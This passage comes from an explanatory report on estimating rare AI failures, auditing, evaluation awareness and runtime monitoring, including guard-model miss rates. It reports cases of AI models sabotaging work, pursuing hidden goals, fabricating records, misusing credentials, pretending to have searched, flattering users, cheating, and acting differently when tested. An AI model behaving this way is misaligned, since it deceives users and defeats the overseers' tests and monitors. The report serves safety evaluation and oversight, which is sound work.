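To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

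Underestimates matter most for safety, because they make a product look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence for each topic. This is narrower than the probability of harmful advice in general, because a model could give the same information in many other words. They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. When the worst query's probability of producing the keyword was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly predicted the higher result three quarters of the time.

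In another experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions that developers give a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

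None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but they could not check this because it would have meant generating that many.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a low elicitation probability takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples will contain only one on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testers miss when they take a single answer, and proposes a way to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples.

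They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around refusals. First they generated one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and used an automated judge to check for harmful ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
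|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can change as well. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one answer each but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. Some of the increase comes from random sampling, which was used for the 10,000 answers but not for the single answers.

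The cheaper method is *importance sampling*, which statisticians have long used for rare events. Instead of waiting for the model under test to produce a harmful answer, the tester samples from a deliberately less safe version of it, which produces harmful answers more often. The tester then gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability that the model under test gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the less safe version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

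(1/k) × the sum over all samples of [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the model under test gives once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version gives once in 10. About 50 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be that answer. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct rate. A tester who drew 500 samples from the model under test would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

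The estimate is right on average as long as the less safe version can give every answer that the original can. A single run can still be far off if the two models tend to fail in different ways, because a harmful answer typical of the original may never appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a less safe version that stays close to the original. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

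The comparison offers little support for estimates of lower probabilities. When the probability is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples for each request contain about one harmful answer, which is too few for a precise check. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm.

The method also makes it practical to study how the wording of a request affects the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

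Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the worst case among queries they had set aside. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were accurate when the researchers tested 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. Because the split was random, nearly every request had some of its rewordings in each part. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but is much weaker evidence that it can do so for new subjects.

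Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial products rarely have. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, but testers would also need a realistic simulation of the user.

### When the assumptions fail

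The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same case. For example, if the 128 responses in which ChatGPT Health missed no emergency were independent trials, the 95% bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. But they covered only eight cases, in 16 variants each. If the product handles all variants of a case alike, there are effectively only eight trials, and the bound is 31%. The right bound is probably between these two figures, but the number of responses alone isn't enough to determine it.

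Test queries also have to resemble those in use. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 questions put to the triage assistant describe an emergency. A clean result puts the overall failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, but the assistant could still miss nearly one emergency in ten. If emergencies are more common among real users than in the test, the overall bound is wrong too. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. Jones and colleagues' forecasts apply only to more queries of the same kind, so they can be wrong if the queries change, and people who want harmful answers will adapt theirs to whatever works.

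The judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. If it misses a fifth of all failures, the bound after n clean trials rises only from 3/n to 3.75/n. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a model never gave a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000. Over 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. Such false alarms can't explain all of Angell and colleagues' results, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. That implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 for that model's answers, though the rate may be higher for other models. Correcting for the judge's error rates works for common failures, but here it would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few parts in 100,000. People would have to read a very large number of answers to measure it that precisely.

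Finally, both newer methods measure only a behaviour that somebody has named in advance. Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of a chosen sentence or answer, and Angell and colleagues use a judge that checks for a particular kind of harm. If an answer is bad in some other way, h(x) is 0 and the answer adds nothing to the estimate, however often the model gives it. More samples make the estimate for the named behaviour more precise, but they still don't count other failures. The less safe version doesn't help either, because its makers chose it to produce more of the named behaviour.

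The 3/n rule is slightly more general, since it covers whatever the judge would have flagged. If clinicians read all 3,000 answers and object to none, the bound applies to every fault they would have noticed, including kinds nobody had listed. If an automated judge checks only for missed emergencies, the bound covers nothing else, and the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health could have disappeared in all 3,000 trials without causing a single one to fail.

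## How can testers find failures that nobody thought to look for?

Testers can measure a failure rate only if they have a judge that recognises the failure, so they also need ways to find failures that nobody has described yet. They can work out on paper how a system could do harm even if every part works. They can also let people, programs or real users explore the system without a fixed list of tests.

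### Looking for unsafe interactions

In traditional hazard analysis, engineers divide a system into components and work out how each could fail. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions between components, even when every component works as designed. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making now use STPA.

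Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which the crisis banner of a triage assistant can illustrate. Analysts first list the losses that nobody would accept, such as a user's suicide, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that a person at risk never sees the crisis line's number. The analysts then draw a diagram of what controls what. Here, a detector reads the user's messages and tells the page when to show the banner, and staff adjust the detector after reading complaints. Next, they take each command in the diagram and ask whether it could do harm if it

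- never comes
- comes in the wrong situation
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The command to show the banner might never come because the detector reads only the latest message, or because other medical details in the message affect its result. Testers could then add such details to messages about suicide and check whether the banner still appears. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to their case, ChatGPT Health's banner disappeared. To find this failure, an analyst would only have had to think of irrelevant details in general, not laboratory results in particular.

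Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers identified defects while working part-time for five months. Google itself estimates that finding these defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The estimate concerns the reliability of online services rather than learned models.

STPA depends on the list of losses it starts from. *From Silos to Systems* points out that people disagree about which effects of an AI system are harmful, whereas everybody agrees that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe. The analysis also can't show what a learned component will do with a given input, so somebody still has to run the tests it suggests. According to Mylius, the developers of the largest models describe using workshops and expert discussions to identify hazards, but no systematic method like STPA.

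### Red-teaming by people

In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail. They can choose each input based on the last answer and notice problems they weren't looking for. This makes red-teaming more flexible than a fixed test set, but its success depends on how skilled the testers are and how much time they have.

Researchers can measure how well testers find unexpected failures by hiding a known fault in a model. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. They could study the training data, the model's internal numbers and its behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. It also cites a 2025 study in which auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify models that underperformed on purpose. Outside testers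 of commercial products usually see only inputs and outputs too.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also knew that something was hidden in the model, which testers of an ordinary product do not know. The experiment is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

### Replaying real conversations

Automated search can try far more inputs than people can, as in the driving simulations that Wotawa describes. A similar search for a chatbot needs to simulate users' requests realistically, which is harder than simulating traffic.

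In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI avoid this difficulty by using real conversations. They take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated auditor then searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other programs count the known kinds to forecast how common each will be after release.

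The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over that period was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. When they applied the method to that release retrospectively, the auditor found the problem. This is encouraging, but it is a single, fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

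The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for the calculator problem, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 answers instead of 1.7). Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

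Replaying conversations can find triggers that nobody listed, because users supplied the inputs. It still misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain no requests for features that didn't exist yet. Because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation, the method cannot show how a user would react to that answer or how the conversation would continue.

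### Auditing by AI agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model. It prompts that model and uses the responses to choose what to try next, much as a human red-teamer does, but developers can run hundreds of copies at once. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported tests of three such agents on models in which researchers had planted faults.

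One agent tried to solve the puzzle that Anthropic had set its four human teams. Working alone, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, but it produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

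In *AuditBench*, a larger experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An automated judge counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

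The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which automatically wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with an accidental fault.

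These success rates are of little use for judging how often agents make false findings, because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model. Some guesses counted as wrong may have been right, since Llama 3.3 had quirks of its own. One tool clearly produced false leads. It altered the model's internal numbers to make the model's answers more honest, but the altered models' answers often described faults the models did not have. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

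In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could tell saboteurs from sound models. They used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had trained three, but not the other two, to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations in all, and a researcher who did not know which versions were which had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs.

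The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had correctly marked incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The two sound versions also looked suspicious enough that the researcher would have investigated both further before a real release. One of them gave a clearly false report when asked to monitor another system. Both also scored worse than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released, so a rule based on worse scores would have flagged all five versions.

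The saboteurs didn't try to hide, which made the task easier. Even so, the experiment shows why a person should read the most suspicious conversations instead of relying on an average. Agents have also found faults that nobody planted. Infobae's news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. It doesn't give the number of false alarms.

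### Staged release

A developer can also release a system in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers or a small share of users, and finally to everyone. Real users try things that no tester would, and a failure in an early stage harms fewer people. By the 3/n rule, a stage with 30,000 independent conversations will probably include a failure that affects one in 10,000 conversations, but somebody must still notice it and report it.

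OpenAI used its own staff in this way with a model designed to work for long periods. After several incidents, it paused internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and rebuilt the safeguards. It says better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these checks in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared too much towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

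The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Analysts use STPA to look for this kind of interaction.

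Before the release, OpenAI's checks gave conflicting results:

- *Offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. They also covered personality.
- *An A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
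- *Expert spot checks*, in which experienced staff talk to the model, produced some doubts. Several testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the hands-on testing explicitly looked for sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

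The company therefore had to weigh good figures against the impressions of a few testers. It launched because the users in the A/B test had reacted well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. It describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and thanks the people who spoke up. OpenAI does not quote these users or give the number who complained in either account. It says it came to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal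 advice, which had not been a main concern before.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block one even if the A/B test looked good. Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training, improve its offline and A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of each update.

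### A longer list or a different decision rule?

A sycophancy test would probably have stopped the release if a bad result could have blocked it. That condition matters because OpenAI already had deception tests, and they rarely blocked anything. The failure was strong enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, and sycophancy is not especially hard to test for. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat. It was less successful with models that agreed with users who were wrong, identifying them in only 17 of 64 attempts.

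A different decision rule could have worked without anyone naming the problem first. For example, OpenAI could have required that when experienced testers felt something was wrong, the launch would wait until somebody found out what it was. That would at least have delayed this update, and a closer look at the testers' conversations might have revealed the sycophancy. The rule could also help with other unfamiliar failures that a sycophancy test would miss.

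The main objection is that vague doubts are common and often mistaken. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't work out how many launches such a rule would delay needlessly. The delays would probably have done little harm in this case. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and waiting an extra week for each would only have postponed the improvements.

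The A/B test also deserved less weight than it received. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well on such a test because it flatters them. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model in a different way.

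### When a model recognises a test

Any test before release may also mislead because language models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some behave differently when they detect a test. A model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Researchers have measured this ability by showing models records of conversations and asking which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. Williams and colleagues found a larger difference with OpenAI's own data, where GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations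 from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones.

Both studies asked the model directly, which shows what it can do but not whether it considers the question unprompted. Testers can check this by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 14% of samples. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers published a study in November 2026 that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests and models, so they don't measure a trend.

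In the November study, all six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified this aim in their reasoning, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions. How a model interpreted the test's aim therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

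A small experiment points the other way. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving two Anthropic models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the earlier Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

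Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal states differed between tests and real use in all six open models it examined.

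Anthropic also looks at internal states. In another forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports the company's figures for the share of conversations in which recognising a test appeared to influence a concrete choice: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look safer or less safe than it is.

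These results weaken the evidence from tests, and larger samples cannot fix the problem. The 3/n rule is valid only if a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. If it behaves better in testing, 3,000 trials without a failure may be poor evidence of its failure rate in use. Testers cannot apply a standard correction either, because the effect differs in size and direction between models and tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

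More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as in real use. This may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a simulation that looks real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, especially if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Developers therefore have to measure how often each new model recognises tests and publish the result beside its test scores, as Li and colleagues recommend.

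### Which method suits which failure?

The methods differ in how well they handle the three cases of unanticipated failure.

| Method | Known kind, unknown trigger | Unlisted, but a person would recognise it | Each answer passes, but harm builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Suggests conditions to test | Can find it if it leads to a listed loss | Can find it if analysts list the long-term harm as a loss |
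| Human red-teaming | Good, but covers few inputs | Well suited | Weak in short sessions |
| Replaying conversations | Good for triggers common in past use | Depends on the automated auditor | Weak if the auditor grades answers singly |
| Auditing agents | Good, with many varied inputs | Finds some, if a person reads the evidence | Possible in long conversations, but unreliable |
| Staged release | Good for triggers common in real use | Good if users report it and the developer acts | Possible if the stage is long and measures the right outcome |

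Harm that builds up is the hardest to find. One behaviour in *AuditBench* was enthusiasm that grew during a conversation. Summaries from an auditing program described the change directly, but the agent that read them misclassified it as sycophancy. Over-referral by a triage assistant would be easier to find. A developer could replay 100,000 conversations and compare how often the old and new versions recommend a doctor. But somebody would have to think of making this comparison, and would need evidence about patients to decide how many referrals are too many.

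Sycophancy can belong to more than one case. A tester may recognise a single flattering answer as a fault, while the user who receives it gives it a thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on such short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial would help only if it also measured something other than approval, such as whether people made worse decisions after taking the model's advice.

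## What can monitoring and fallback plans catch once a system is in use?

Tests before release use inputs that somebody invented or that earlier users supplied. After release, the developer can watch how the system handles new inputs and step in when something looks wrong. Stepping in requires a fallback plan, which sets out what the system or its operators do when the system behaves unexpectedly.

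### Watching inputs, performance and rules

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications. Model performance, drift in the input data and anomalous inputs were among the most commonly monitored items.

Developers can monitor performance directly by comparing the system's answers with correct ones, but once the system is in use, they often get the correct answers late or never. For example, the developer of a triage assistant rarely learns what was wrong with a user who asked about chest pain. Nearly half of the publications describe methods that don't need correct answers. Some of these methods run a second model and look for disagreements, and others track how confident the model is.

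Many monitors compare recent inputs with older ones. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_old(x)|.

If 30% of the people in the training data were under 40 and 50% of this week's users are, the gap at age 40 is 0.2, so D is at least 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a chosen threshold. As Naveed and colleagues point out, such a shift may not affect performance, since younger users may be just as easy to advise. Performance can also fall without any shift in the inputs. If a new virus makes an ordinary cough more dangerous, users may describe the same symptoms while the right advice changes.

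*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that monitors have to detect both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. A single unusual input calls for a response during the conversation, while a shift may require retraining the model and the monitor and revising the argument that the system is safe.

Other monitors check outputs against rules. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes three levels of checks for language models:

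- *Syntactic* checks look for forbidden words or patterns, such as a drug dose in a triage answer.
- *Semantic* checks apply rules about meaning or the order of events. For example, once a user reports crushing chest pain, no later answer may recommend waiting at home.
- *Predictive* checks estimate whether a violation is about to happen.

The semantic rule in this example works only if a component recognises crushing chest pain from the user's own words. That component is usually another learned model, which makes its own errors. Ferrando proposes a research programme and reports no experiments.

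Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, tested predictive monitors in simulation. In one example, a plane approaches a runway on which vehicles are moving, and the monitor receives only noisy observations of the vehicles. It estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. A low threshold causes needless aborted landings, while a high one lets dangerous approaches continue.

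The monitor uses simulated runs to estimate a range for the probability of each movement. It then reports the highest risk that those ranges allow, so its estimates are most cautious for situations that were rare in the runs. In most tests it almost never underestimated the risk. The main exception was a simple board game in which the researchers had withheld some relevant variables from the monitor. Of the two largest airport models, one run did not finish within 12 hours and the other gave estimates far from the correct values.

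### Recognising unfamiliar conversations

Many language-model products have a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. It learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of harm that the examples leave out. To measure this, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested the models on those seven.

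They also tried adding an *out-of-distribution monitor*, which measures how much a conversation differs from the training data. It uses the guard model's internal state, a list of numbers h(x) that the network computes for each conversation x. The researchers calculated the average μ of these lists over safe training conversations, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new conversation is then

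d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)].

With one number, this distance is how many standard deviations the conversation is from the average. With several, it also reflects how unusual their combination is. Suppose two internal numbers both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A conversation with the values 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of 1.5. One with the values 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

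The simplest detection rule is to flag a conversation if d(x) > t, with t set so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed it. Feng and colleagues combined the distance with the guard model's own score g(x), and flagged a conversation if

g(x) + λd(x) > t.

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of familiar harms, and again set t to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The results below are for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B.

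| Kind of unsafe conversation | Flagged by guard model alone | Flagged with distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Tricks to get around refusals | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
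| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance helped with every kind, but the combined monitor still missed more than 90% of the conversations in three of the kinds. One reason may be that the network's internal states leave out distinctions that did not matter in training. If training did not require a network to distinguish true reports about a tool from false ones, it may represent both in much the same way.

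The out-of-distribution monitor also flagged harmless conversations because they were unfamiliar. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data that define what counts as familiar cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. This fix is easy, but someone first has to check that the new conversations are harmless, and each new language or feature could cause many more false alarms.

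Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of harm, so these percentages don't predict how well those models work. But more varied training may not be enough for a model to detect kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. When Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds, the models got clearly better at detecting the seventh in only some cases.

The scheming conversations give some evidence on monitoring a model's written reasoning. In them, the model plans to do harm later, and its reasoning shows that it suspects a test. The best monitor, which also measured how surprising the wording was, flagged only 51.4% of these conversations. A monitor built specifically to look for such plans might do better, but it would still miss anything the model does not write down, and models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

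### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a system runs a million times a day and 10 of the runs are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones produces

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or one in 112.

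If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking the day's alarms takes 168 hours, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Each of them would see a real case about once every two or three shifts, which would make it hard to stay attentive. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only one had preventing alert fatigue as a goal.

A stricter threshold leaves fewer alarms to check but misses more harmful runs. If the monitor caught 50% of harmful runs and flagged 0.01% of harmless ones, it would raise about 105 alarms a day, 5 of them real. Two or three people could check them all, but five harmful runs a day would go unnoticed instead of one. For the monitor to still catch 90% of harmful runs and for half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about nine harmless runs in a million.

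Feng and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day here. If the ten harmful runs were spread evenly over the study's seven unfamiliar kinds, the guard model alone would catch about 3.1 a day and the combined monitor about 3.8, or roughly two more every three days.

The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. A triage assistant that shows an emergency number to 1,000 people who don't need it does little damage, but locking 1,000 people out of their accounts is worse. In the original example, there are 111 false alarms for every real one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than 111 times the harm done by a false alarm.

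Developers can also use a fast monitor to screen every run and a slower one to check the runs that the first one flags. If the second monitor kept 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms would remain. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues combined five guard models, but the models' scores were so similar that the group caught slightly fewer unfamiliar harms than one guard model did.

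The number of alarms is a poor measure of whether harm is increasing. If harmful runs doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the expected number of alarms would rise from 1,009 to 1,018, but that number typically varies by about 30 from day to day by chance alone. Harmful runs that the monitor misses are even harder to find, since a random check of 10,000 unflagged runs would have only a 1% chance of including the one missed that day. To estimate how much a monitor misses, developers therefore usually have to plant harmful examples, and they can only plant kinds they already know.

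### Handing control to a simpler system

A robot or a car can't wait ten minutes for a person to check an alarm. In the *simplex arrangement*, a learned controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller when the system is about to leave a safe region. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup because copies are vulnerable to the same design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

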